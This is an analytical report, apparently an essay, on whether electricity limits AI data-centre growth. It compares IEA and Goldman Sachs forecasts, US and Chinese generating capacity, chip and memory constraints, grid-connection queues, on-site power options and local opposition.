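Electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive, gas turbines take about five, and many sites face long waits for a grid connection. The conflict in the Middle East has also disrupted supplies of helium, which chip factories use for cooling and have no substitute for.

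Sales figures allow a rough test of the memory limit. In the third quarter of 2025, AI chips were selling at a rate of 8.4 GW of rated power a year. If that rate kept doubling every year, chips alone would pass 20 GW a year around the end of 2026, four years before the IEA expects AI servers to reach that level, and would pass the 25 GW limit in early 2027. Servers need more power than the chips inside them, so they should reach the limit sooner. If sales level off in 2027, the IEA will have been right about the bottleneck, but if they keep growing, its projection for 2030 is probably much too low.

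Memory supply cannot explain the whole projection, however. The IEA expects 20 GW a year in 2030, which is less than the 25 GW that memory makers can already support, and they will have had time to build new factories by then. Something else must limit sales in the later years, most likely money. The IEA's projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. Hyperscalers and newer cloud companies had already announced $715 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Some of that pays for other things, and other companies also build data centres, but the Base Case is roughly what would happen if investment stayed near its 2026 level through 2030.

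The trend, by contrast, requires these companies' spending to keep growing about 1.7-fold a year, as it has recently, reaching about $6 trillion a year by 2030. Their 2026 budgets already use almost all the cash their businesses generate, and AI companies issued around $200 billion of debt in 2025. Spending could grow this fast only if AI revenue rose very quickly or lenders were willing to wait for it.

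Goldman's forecast for 2028 is also hard to reconcile with the IEA's. If memory still limited the world to 25 GW of AI servers in 2028, cooling and other building equipment would bring the total to 30 to 35 GW, so AI servers could not fill 52 GW of new data centres in the United States alone. Either memory production will grow quickly once the new factories open, or much of the new space will hold ordinary servers or stand partly empty, or many of the projects will finish late.

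### How earlier forecasts have fared

In April 2025, the IEA projected that data centres' electricity use would grow by about 15% a year between 2024 and 2030. It now estimates that consumption rose by 17% in 2025, the first year of that period, from 415 TWh to 485 TWh. The IEA describes this as in line with its projections, which is fair for total consumption.

But this test is weaker than it looks, because nobody meters the world's data centres and the IEA made both the forecast and the 17% estimate. When the IEA published the estimate, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had not yet reported their electricity use for 2025. Their combined consumption had grown by 20% in 2024, to 110 TWh. Errors in the IEA's data on server shipments could make both the forecast and the estimate wrong in the same direction.

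The IEA had expected electricity use by AI servers to grow by 30% a year, but use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. The two figures cover different categories, and growth could still average 30% over six years after a faster start. Still, the fastest-growing part of demand has begun well above its projected average, and its share of the total will rise each year.

Goldman Sachs has raised its forecast of data centres' power demand with each new report. *Generational Growth* (April 2024) forecast growth of 160% by the end of the decade. *AI/data centers' global power surge* (2024) put the rise from 2023 to 2030 at 165%, *Data center power demand* put it at 175%, and *AI/DATA CENTER POWER DEMAND* (March 2026) put it at 220%. If the first forecast also started from 2023, it implied growth of a little under 15% a year. The latest implies 18%. Demand grew by 17% in 2025, faster than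 the first forecast implied and close to the latest.

The bank's capacity forecasts have changed even more, as far as they can be compared. Goldman Sachs' *How AI is transforming data centers and ramping up power demand* forecast that demand from data centres worldwide would reach 92 GW by 2027, about 50% above the level at the time. The bank's analysts now think the United States could add more than half that amount in 2028 alone. The change is partly due to a difference in what the figures measure, since the first is total demand worldwide and the second is planned capacity in one country.

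According to Goldman's analysts, data-centre capacity and demand in the United States had grown by nearly 30% in 2026 by late November, about twice the 15% a year in the IEA's 2025 projection for the country's data centres. Data centres also accounted for more than a third of the growth in US electricity demand. The IEA's figure is a six-year average, so one faster year does not refute it, and Goldman gives a single figure for capacity and demand, which can grow at different rates. But the slowdown that the IEA expects had not reached the United States by late November.

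### The case that demand is overstated

Forecasts could still prove too high. Goldman Sachs noted in 2024 that data centres' power demand stayed flat for years before the AI boom while their workload nearly tripled, because operators used more efficient equipment. A forecast based only on workload growth would have been too high. In the IEA's Headwinds case, efficiency gains offset most of the growth in computing after 2030. So far, AI companies have responded to better chips by buying more of them, but they would have less reason to do so if customers stopped paying for more computing.

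Investors had begun to worry about this by early 2026. The combined market value of the newer cloud companies more than doubled between March and October 2025, then lost almost all of that gain by February 2026. The value of the large hyperscalers stagnated over the same months. Cutting-edge AI data centres cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant, so a company that loses its financing can't keep building for long. In China, developers cancelled many projects after officials, including the president, warned against overinvestment. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

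These are good reasons to distrust forecasts built on announcements, such as the 230 GW of applications in Texas or the unstarted half of Goldman's 52 GW. They are weaker reasons to doubt the IEA's Base Case, which already assumes that growth slows and investment levels off. Consumption would stop at the Headwinds case's 700 TWh only if growth slowed abruptly. At the 2025 growth rate of 17% a year, data centres would pass that level in 2028, and manufacturers are already making or have orders for most of the servers this would require.

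## How fast the world, the United States and China are adding electricity

Projections of AI's average power draw in 2030 range from the IEA's 53 GW to as much as 280 GW if recent growth continues. The world's electricity supply grew by about 97 GW of average power in 2025. Three years of growth at that rate would cover even the higher projection if all of it went to AI, but factories, air conditioners and cars need most of the new electricity, and more than half of the growth is in China, which has few advanced chips.

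### Present totals

| | Electricity generated in 2025 | Average power | Capacity at end of 2025 | Growth in demand in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 31,800 TWh | 3,630 GW | roughly 10,000 GW | 2.8% |
| China | 10,600 TWh | 1,210 GW | 3,890 GW | 5.1% |
| United States | 4,520 TWh | 516 GW | 1,340 GW | 2.1% |

The world total comes from the energy think tank Ember, as reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). It is about a tenth higher than the IEA's 28,600 TWh, mainly because the IEA leaves out electricity that power plants use themselves or that power lines lose on the way to customers. China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, according to Tian and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026). China's capacity comes from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The American figures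 are from the government's Energy Information Administration (EIA) and combine the large power plants in its *Electricity generation, capacity, and sales in the United States* with small solar systems, mostly on roofs.

In 2025 China's electricity demand rose by about 460 TWh, or 53 GW of average power. American electricity sales rose by 83 TWh, or 9.5 GW. Even that increase was a change for the United States, where generation had been roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, according to Enerdata's *US electricity generation hits new record at 4,430 TWh in 2025*. American utilities therefore had little reason to expand for more than a decade before the AI boom.

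Data centres' share of the total is less certain than the total. The Energy Institute, which publishes a yearly statistical review, puts their use at 788 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new*. That is over 60% more than the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025, but only about 2.5% of world generation.

### Who needs the new electricity

The IEA's *Electricity 2026* forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by 3.6% a year to 2030. That would add about 1,100 TWh each year, or 126 GW of average power, compared with 80 GW a year over the past decade.

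Buildings account for 49% of the growth of 126 GW a year, or about 62 GW. Almost half of that goes to air conditioning, heat pumps and data centres. Transport, mainly electric vehicles, takes a little over 10%, or about 13 GW. The remaining 50 GW or so goes mostly to industry. The IEA projects that data centres will take only about 11 GW a year, so other users will take about 115 GW.

However, none of these users has reserved its share. AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity than most factories, so some of the growth could shift to data centres, which would raise prices for everyone else. If AI's power demand kept doubling every fourteen months, its average draw would rise by 95 to 165 GW during 2030. That is about as much as the IEA expects the whole world to add that year for all purposes.

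The US electricity supply would come under strain much sooner. The IEA expects American consumption to rise by about 420 TWh over five years, or slightly under 10 GW a year, with data centres accounting for about half of the increase. Goldman's analysts expect 18 GW of new data-centre capacity in the country in 2026. At 60% to 80% utilisation, those data centres would draw 11 to 14 GW once full, which is more than the yearly increase the IEA expects for all American users. China's consumption is set to grow by 520 TWh a year, or 59 GW.

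### How much capacity each country is building

China connected about 429 GW of new generating capacity in 2024, while the United States connected roughly 50 GW. In 2025 China added 543 GW, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). American developers added 53 GW that year, the most since 2002, and planned a record 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American totals include 15 GW of batteries in 2025 and a planned 24 GW in 2026, which store electricity but don't generate it. They exclude small solar systems, which added 6.3 GW in 2025, according to Electrek (2026).

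China has added capacity more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. Its total reached 4,160 GW at the end of October, 10.9% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in the Chinese business news report *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (第一财经, 2026). In October 2025, yearly growth was 17.3% (Porylo, *China Installed Power Capacity Up 17.3% Y/Y*). China added about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, a third less than in the same period of 2025, and its solar additions fell by about half. The comparison exaggerates the solar slowdown because the 2025 figure includes projects that developers rushed to finish before new pricing rules took effect that June.

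The government's plans also imply a slower pace. Tian and Wen report that China aims to add 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. This averages 300 GW a year, well below what China added in 2025 but still several times what the United States is building.

### What the new plants will produce

Capacity figures overstate how much electricity these additions will supply, because most of them are solar and wind. The capacity factor of each source, calculated from its output and capacity in 2025, gives a better estimate:

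| New capacity | Capacity | Capacity factor | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025: solar and wind | 434 GW | 16% | 71 GW |
| China, 2025: coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other | 109 GW | 47% | 52 GW |
| United States, 2026 plan: solar | 43.4 GW | 25% | 11 GW |
| United States, 2026 plan: wind | 11.8 GW | 34% | 4 GW |
| United States, 2026 plan: gas | 6.3 GW | 40% | 2.5 GW |
| United States, 2026 plan: batteries | 24 GW | none | 0 GW |

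China's low figure for solar and wind is based on official data in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Solar and wind made up 47.3% of the country's capacity at the end of 2025 but generated 22% of its electricity that year. American solar farms generate more electricity relative to their capacity, mainly because many are in sunny states and have panels that follow the sun. The American wind figure is based on the combined wind and solar output in EIA's *Wind and solar generated a record 17% of U.S. electricity in 2025* (2026).

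On these estimates, the plants China added in 2025 can produce an average of about 120 GW, nearly as much as the extra supply the IEA expects the whole world to need each year. By the same method, the plants the United States added in 2025 can produce about 12 GW, so China led by about ten to one in output as well as in capacity. The plants the United States plans to add in 2026 would produce about 17 GW, before subtracting the output of plants that close.

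The gas figure is the least certain because it assumes that new gas plants run as little as the average American gas plant does today. A plant that supplies a data centre would run most of the time and might produce twice as much electricity.

### How quickly each source can grow

Solar power is the only major source whose output has grown exponentially over the past decade. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), the world generated 256 TWh of solar electricity in 2015 and 2,778 TWh in 2025. Output grew nearly elevenfold, or by an average of 27% a year, a rate that doubles it in just under three years. In 2025 it grew by 30%, adding 636 TWh, or 73 GW of average power, which met three-quarters of the growth in world electricity demand.

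Solar manufacturing has had to grow exponentially too, because the stock of panels can only keep growing by a constant percentage each year if the number of new panels grows by the same percentage. Developers installed about 50 GW of panels worldwide in 2015. In 2025 they installed 647 GW, about thirteen times as much, according to a TaiyangNews article on the think tank Ember's review. Factories, most of them in China, could already make more than 1,000 GW of panels a year by 2024. A solar farm takes only a year or two to build once it has land, permits and a grid connection, so neither panels nor construction time is the main limit on growth.

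The IEA nevertheless expects solar to grow linearly, with output rising by a little over 600 TWh a year to 2030, about the same increase as in 2025. That would bring solar output to roughly 5,800 TWh in 2030, compared with about 9,100 TWh if it grew by 27% a year. The difference of 3,300 TWh is more than the 1,400 to 2,500 TWh that AI would use in 2030 if its power demand kept doubling every fourteen months. Measured over a full year, solar could therefore supply all of AI's electricity until 2030 if it kept growing exponentially, even on the steeper trend, although AI's demand would still be doubling more than twice as fast as solar supply.

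China's figures for 2026 make the IEA's caution look reasonable. China accounted for more than half of the growth in world solar capacity in 2025. Its additions are down by about half in 2026, so installations elsewhere would have to rise by more than half to keep annual additions worldwide from falling.

Solar also needs storage to run data centres at night. Batteries are growing faster than solar, but from a smaller base. Ember estimates that developers installed 250 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of battery storage worldwide in 2025, 46% more than in 2024, while battery costs fell by 45%. At one full charge a day, these batteries could shift 14% of the year's new solar output from midday to other hours. A data centre that draws a constant 1 GW might need about 16 GWh of storage for the hours when its panels produce too little, so the batteries installed in 2025 could support about 16 GW of data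 centres. Cloudy days would require more storage or another source of power. If installations kept growing 46% a year, developers would install enough batteries in 2030 to support about 100 GW more.

American developers are pairing more solar farms with batteries. By September 2026, over 16% of that year's new large-scale solar capacity had storage on the same site, compared with 2% in 2017, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026). The share exceeds 30% in plans for 2027 and 2028. Walton (2026), in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by*, reports an EIA forecast that the power sector could install more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027, slightly more than the 24 GW planned for 2026.

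Wind output grew by about 205 TWh in 2025, or 23 GW of average power. Wind often blows at night, so it complements solar, but its output is growing much more slowly. In the United States, yearly additions of wind capacity fell from more than 14 GW in 2020 and 2021 to less than 6 GW in 2025.

Gas plants can run day and night, which suits data centres. But world gas generation grew by only about 35 TWh in 2025, or 4 GW of average power. Gas supplies a little over a fifth of the world's electricity, so the 2.6% annual growth the IEA expects to 2030 would add roughly 20 GW of average power a year. Turbines take about five years to arrive, so most plants opening in 2026 were decided on before AI demand surged. This helps explain why American developers planned to add only 6.3 GW of gas capacity that year.

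In the short run, existing American gas plants could supply more additional electricity than new capacity. They have about 510 GW of capacity and ran at about 40% of it in 2025. At 50%, they would supply another 51 GW on average, over four times the output of all the capacity the country added that year. They could not supply this extra power at every hour, though, because the grid needs most of them when demand peaks. A data centre that can reduce its draw during those hours, or switch to its own generators, could use much more of this spare output than one that needs full power all year.

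Nuclear power grows slowly because reactors take a long time to build. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took more than ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. Chinese builders usually need five to seven years, and the IEA expects China to account for about 40% of the growth in nuclear output to 2030. The industry expanded faster in the mid-1980s, when the world connected roughly 30 GW of reactors a year. At today's American capacity factor of about 92%, that much capacity would supply 28 GW on average. Even if builders returned to that pace, a reactor begun now would be unlikely to produce electricity before the 2030s.

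Geothermal plants draw heat from underground and also run day and night, but the world has only about 17 GW of them after more than a century of development. Most depend on hot water close to the surface, which is rare. Several companies are adapting drilling methods from the shale gas industry to reach hot, dry rock elsewhere. If this works at scale, geothermal could grow much faster than it has so far, but it is starting from such a small base that it will add little by 2030. Doubling its capacity would add only about half as much electricity as wind power gains in a single year.

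### China has the electricity and the United States has the chips

China has far more spare electricity than its AI industry can use. Its plants other than wind and solar ran at about 47% of capacity in 2025. At 55%, they would supply another 160 GW, three times the average draw of all the world's data centres that year. Some of that capacity has to stand ready for peaks in demand, and hydroelectric plants depend on rainfall, but the margin is very large and has probably widened since. Output from China's larger power plants rose by only 1.8% in the first ten months of 2026, according to a statistics bureau headline carried by 第一财经, while capacity grew by 10.9%. The output figure leaves out many small solar systems, so total generation grew somewhat faster.

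The United States has more than twice as much data-centre capacity as China, on a much smaller electricity system. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate that the United States will have 56 GW by the end of 2026 and China just over 24 GW. At full power, American data centres would need about 11% of the country's average generation, and Chinese data centres about 2% of China's.

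A Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how little computing China gets from its abundant power. Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips, but US export controls restrict its access to the most advanced manufacturing. In Epoch AI's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, calculated how much heat they could remove, and used that to work out how much computing equipment the buildings could hold. Four buildings could support 286 MW. Moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers suggested that three of them were running. From Huawei's chip sales and the dates when the buildings opened, they estimated that the site had about 113,000 AI chips, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

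This makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The estimate of Horinger's capacity is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about an eighth of the American site's capacity.

The chips also use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 MW, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with about 1.1 kW at Colossus 2. China can easily provide the extra electricity. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of the two chip models used at Horinger. If each needed as much power as the average chip there, together they would need about 2.3 GW before cooling. The power plants that China completed in an average week of 2025 can supply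 that much.

More electricity would therefore do little for Chinese AI until the country can make or buy more chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

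American companies have the opposite problem. OpenAI has warned that the United States can't keep its lead in AI if an "electron gap" with China persists, and has urged the government to speed up construction of new power plants. OpenAI would benefit from faster permits, so it has a reason to make the gap sound urgent, but China is in fact building faster. Elon Musk, who also calls electricity the main constraint on AI, predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power. That could happen only if China also closed the gap in chips, which is unlikely before the end of the decade, according to Epoch AI's projections. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

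## Why new data centres wait for power, and how they get around the wait

American companies can buy the best AI chips but often wait years for the electricity to run them. A developer with land and money still needs a grid operator to study the connection, a utility to strengthen its network, manufacturers to deliver transformers, power plants to meet the extra demand, and local officials to grant permits. A delay in any of these can leave a finished building without power.

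### From application to connection

When a developer applies to connect a data centre or a power plant, the grid operator's engineers add the project to a computer model of the network and simulate the hours of highest demand. If a line or substation would overload, they work out which parts need upgrading and send the developer a cost estimate. If the developer accepts, a second study covers the physical connection and produces another estimate. The two sides then sign a connection agreement, and the utility starts work on the upgrades.

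Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes the delays largely to the rules of the grid-connection queue. Operators have traditionally taken applications in order of arrival, including the speculative and duplicate ones that inflate demand forecasts. Most applicants later withdraw. When one does, the upgrades it would have paid for are removed from the operator's grid model, and engineers may have to restudy the projects behind it. In an extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project had started operating. Many operators now study projects in groups, so a single withdrawal is less disruptive.

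The best records of waiting times cover power plants, which queue separately from data centres. The median American plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months by 2023. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) found the same 55 months in *Queued Up* for plants completed in 2024. The wait may have peaked since then. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), it was about 66 months for plants completed in 2025 and about 58 months for those completed in the first half of 2026.

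The queue has also shrunk, from nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 1,919 GW in June 2026, mainly because developers withdrew many projects. They will probably build only a small part of what remains. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported by the American Public Power Association.

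Figures for data centres are less complete. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, an early 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise 500 MW for 2027 and later postpone it to 2029, usually without paying a penalty.

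Many of these delays come from waiting for equipment. Large gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. A new gas plant therefore takes at least four years to complete, where it used to take two. New long-distance power lines take even longer. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites ten-year delays for permits and connections.

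Faster studies alone would not solve the problem. PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. Since 2020, developers there have abandoned about 24 GW of power projects that already had signed connection agreements. Some lost their permits, and others couldn't get equipment or raise the money. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes to project schedules there between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays for 23%.

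### Connections, energy and peak capacity

Works in Progress argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres and lacks only the means to deliver it. This is largely true over a whole year. Utilities build grids for the few hours of highest demand, which leaves much of the equipment idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024.

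But little of that capacity is spare when demand peaks. The grid also needs a reserve for breakdowns, and this reserve is shrinking. PJM buys capacity in advance through auctions, and the one for 2027/28 left it with a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a shortfall of about 6.5 GW. The next auction fell 6.8 GW short, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*.

New solar and wind farms do little to close this gap because they may produce nothing when demand peaks. PJM, as quoted by CSIS, counts a gigawatt of solar as only 0.13 GW of dependable capacity, compared with 0.34 GW for onshore wind, 0.78 GW for gas and 0.95 GW for nuclear. At these ratings, the solar, wind and gas plants that American developers planned to open in 2026 would add about 15 GW of dependable capacity, excluding batteries and plant closures. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also estimate about 15 GW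 a year, using a model of 40,000 generating units. They expect 21 GW of new data centres in 2026 and calculate that the country will run out of spare capacity by 2027.

Projects in the queue could cover part of the shortfall. When PJM reopened its queue, it received applications from 811 projects with a combined capacity of 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. If developers complete 13% of that capacity, as they have in the past, PJM will gain about 29 GW. It expects demand to grow by 30 GW by 2030, so the new plants would barely keep up even if they all opened in time, and less than their full capacity would count towards meeting peak demand.

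The United States thus has plenty of energy over the year, but some regions have too little dependable capacity at peak demand, and connections are slow almost everywhere. A company that brings its own power plant can avoid both problems. A company that can switch off its data centre at peak demand avoids the capacity shortage but still needs a connection.

### Power plants on site

When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. It planned to switch to the grid once the utility had upgraded its lines, and to keep the turbines for emergencies. Most developers that build their own power plants also see them as a temporary source until they can connect to the grid. Meta, however, has designed a campus in Ohio that will never connect to PJM's grid.

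A data centre without a grid connection needs spare generators because it can't draw on the hundreds of other plants that a grid can use when one fails. AI computing also causes abrupt swings in demand, sometimes by more than half of a site's capacity within a second. The IEA puts the spare capacity at 30% to 70%, so a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of gas plants.

Some AI companies reduce this requirement by accepting more interruptions. Operators have traditionally aimed to keep data centres running 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. At many of its AI sites, Meta aims for 99%, which allows 88 hours, and has no backup generators.

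Forecasts of on-site power differ widely. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Its satellite images show that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned American projects. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They expect equipment sales to pass 50 GW a year by 2029, more in one year than the IEA expects in total by 2030.

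Much of this disagreement is about demand for computing. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 84 GW of data centres a year by 2030, while the IEA expects the whole world to add about 20 GW of AI servers that year. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors in the equipment industry, who stand to gain from rapid growth.

The other disagreement is about turbine supply. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site plants will be faster than the grid once many developers want them. Late that year, buyers of large turbines faced waits of five to seven years, and manufacturers of small ones had sold almost everything they could make until 2028, according to an article that Parekh quotes in *AI*. By June 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues were reporting shorter waits for large turbines and a growing resale market. Developers had also turned to piston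 engines and fuel cells from companies such as Wärtsilä and Bloom Energy. Supply has expanded faster than the IEA's warning implies, though not yet at a rate close to 50 GW a year.

### Solar panels with batteries

A developer that can't get turbines can build a solar farm with batteries, which doesn't need a grid connection either. A data centre that draws a steady 1 GW uses 24 GWh a day. The panels can power it directly for about eight hours, which takes 8 GWh. Batteries must supply the other 16 GWh, and charging them takes about 18 GWh because some energy is lost. The panels therefore need to produce about 26 GWh a day. At a capacity factor of 25%, each gigawatt of panels produces 6 GWh a day, so the site needs at least 4.4 GW of panels, or about 5 GW with a small margin. At five acres per megawatt, 5 GW of panels would cover roughly 100 square kilometres.

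If output falls by a third in winter, 5 GW of panels produce 20 GWh a day, and the site is short by almost a quarter. Long cloudy spells cause larger shortfalls. Adding enough panels and batteries to cover the worst week of the year would be very expensive, so a practical design includes generators that run only when needed.

The total cost is roughly $13 billion. Panels cost $6 billion at an assumed $1.20 per watt. The 18 GWh of storage costs $5.9 billion at $325 per kilowatt-hour, based on a government laboratory's estimate, quoted in Works in Progress, of $1,300 per kilowatt for a four-hour battery. Backup generators add $1 billion at the $1 million per megawatt given by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The battery price is probably too high now. The 45% fall that Ember estimates for 2025 would bring the total down to about $10 billion.

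The AI chips in a 1 GW site cost about $12 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 prices, roughly as much as the solar plant that powers them. But panels last 25 years or more and batteries perhaps 15, while chips may be outdated in five. Spread over those lifetimes, the panels and batteries cost about a quarter as much per year as the chips, ignoring interest. The whole data centre costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt on the IEA's figures, so solar power is a large but not prohibitive expense.

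### Data centres that can cut their demand

Using the grid's spare capacity and cutting demand at the peak is much cheaper. Works in Progress cites a study that found that grids covering most of the United States could accept 76 GW of new demand if the new users disconnected for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky gives the same 76 GW for a 0.25% cut in annual consumption, which is equivalent because 22 hours is 0.25% of a year. A data centre that cut its draw by a quarter would have to do so for about 88 hours a year to make the same reduction.

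The 76 GW is more than the capacity of all American data centres at the end of 2026, which SemiAnalysis puts at 56 GW. Developers could not use all of it, because a data centre also needs local lines that can carry the power. But even a third of it would supply more than a year's worth of new data centres at the 2026 rate of construction.

Operators can cut their demand on the grid without stopping work by moving some computing to another region, running backup generators or drawing on batteries. Each cut would last a few hours at most, so four-hour batteries could cover it. Batteries for a 1 GW site would cost about $1.3 billion, around 3% of the cost of the data centre. Training runs are the hardest to interrupt because thousands of chips have to work in step, so an operator would probably use batteries to keep those running and pause less urgent work.

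The rules are a bigger obstacle than the cost. Texas has moved fastest to change them. Since July 2026, a data centre there can connect at full size if it lets the grid operator reduce its draw when lines are congested. Another arrangement, suited to sites with their own new power plants, limits how much they take from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW data centre might agree never to take more than 100 MW. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees electricity transmission between states, has also approved an interruptible service for large users in SPP, a grid in the central United States, as Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports.

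Elsewhere, regulators are still arguing over who should set the rules for data centres. In June 2026 FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In October it rejected most of PJM's plan to cut supply to large users that had not brought new power plants to match their demand. The commission found that the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

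In November, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Power plants that signed connection agreements in 2025 had typically waited more than three years for them, so a one-year review would be a real improvement, though it would not speed up transformer deliveries.

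### Is electricity the main limit on American computing?

CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on the growth of American computing. It argues that the largest technology companies could not get enough power for the chips they already owned, and that developers cared far more about getting electricity soon than about its price. Epoch AI, however, argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. As Ostrovsky gives the reasoning, a company that can afford the chips can probably afford to get power for them.

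CSIS and Epoch AI interpret xAI's turbines in Memphis differently. CSIS sees them as a sign of how scarce grid power had become, since xAI accepted much higher running costs to use them, while Epoch AI sees them as evidence that a company willing to pay could have power within months.

The costs of the main workarounds support Epoch AI:

| Way to power a 1 GW data centre | What the company builds | Cost to build | Share of data-centre cost |
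|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas | 1.3–1.7 GW of efficient gas plants | $3.3–4.3 billion | 7–9% |
| Solar with batteries | 5 GW of panels, 18 GWh of storage, backup generators | about $13 billion | about 29% |
| Grid connection with cuts at the peak | 1 GW of four-hour batteries | $1.3 billion | about 3% |

The shares are based on a data centre that costs $45 billion, the middle of the IEA's range. The gas row uses Works in Progress's figure of $2,500 per kilowatt for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind. Fuel would add roughly $250 million a year at a gas price of $4 per million British thermal units. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of Anthropic's computing brings in tens of billions of dollars a year. At that rate, a year's delay would cost a company more than a gas plant would.

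However, paying more does not get equipment delivered immediately. The efficient plants in the table take four to six years in some regions, so a company in a hurry has to use smaller engines and turbines that burn more fuel. If every developer bids for the same equipment, some will still have to wait. This limit on supply is the strongest part of the CSIS case, and the shrinking reserves in PJM support it.

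Even so, electricity doesn't appear to have been the tightest limit in 2026. Goldman Sachs found that American data-centre capacity had grown by nearly 30% by late November. Companies also kept ordering chips despite the memory shortage. If large numbers of chips had been waiting for power, buyers would have had good reason to order fewer, and the memory shortage should have eased. SemiAnalysis, whose data CSIS used for its forecast, now expects construction to quadruple by 2030, even though it thinks the grid is running out of spare capacity. It found the turbine shortage far easier to overcome than many people had feared.

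CSIS was probably right that conventional grid connections could not keep up with demand, but wrong that this would limit computing more than the supply of chips did. Power could become the tighter limit around 2028. New factories for memory chips should be open by then, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

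### Local opposition

Many communities do not want data centres, whatever their source of power. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. In a Pew survey that summer, 54% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

Voters acted on these views on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

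Developers can resolve some of these complaints with money. Utilities asked regulators for a record $31 billion in rate increases in 2025, according to Phenomenal World's *Governing the Grid* (2026), and about one in six households was behind on its utility bills. Data centres are only partly responsible. Ostrovsky cites a Berkeley Lab study that found average prices tended to be lower in states where demand grew, because more customers share the fixed costs of the grid. But in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, data centres accounted for up to a quarter of a 76% rise in wholesale prices in the year to early 2026. A developer can address complaints about prices by paying for its own power plants and grid upgrades, which cost little compared with its chips.

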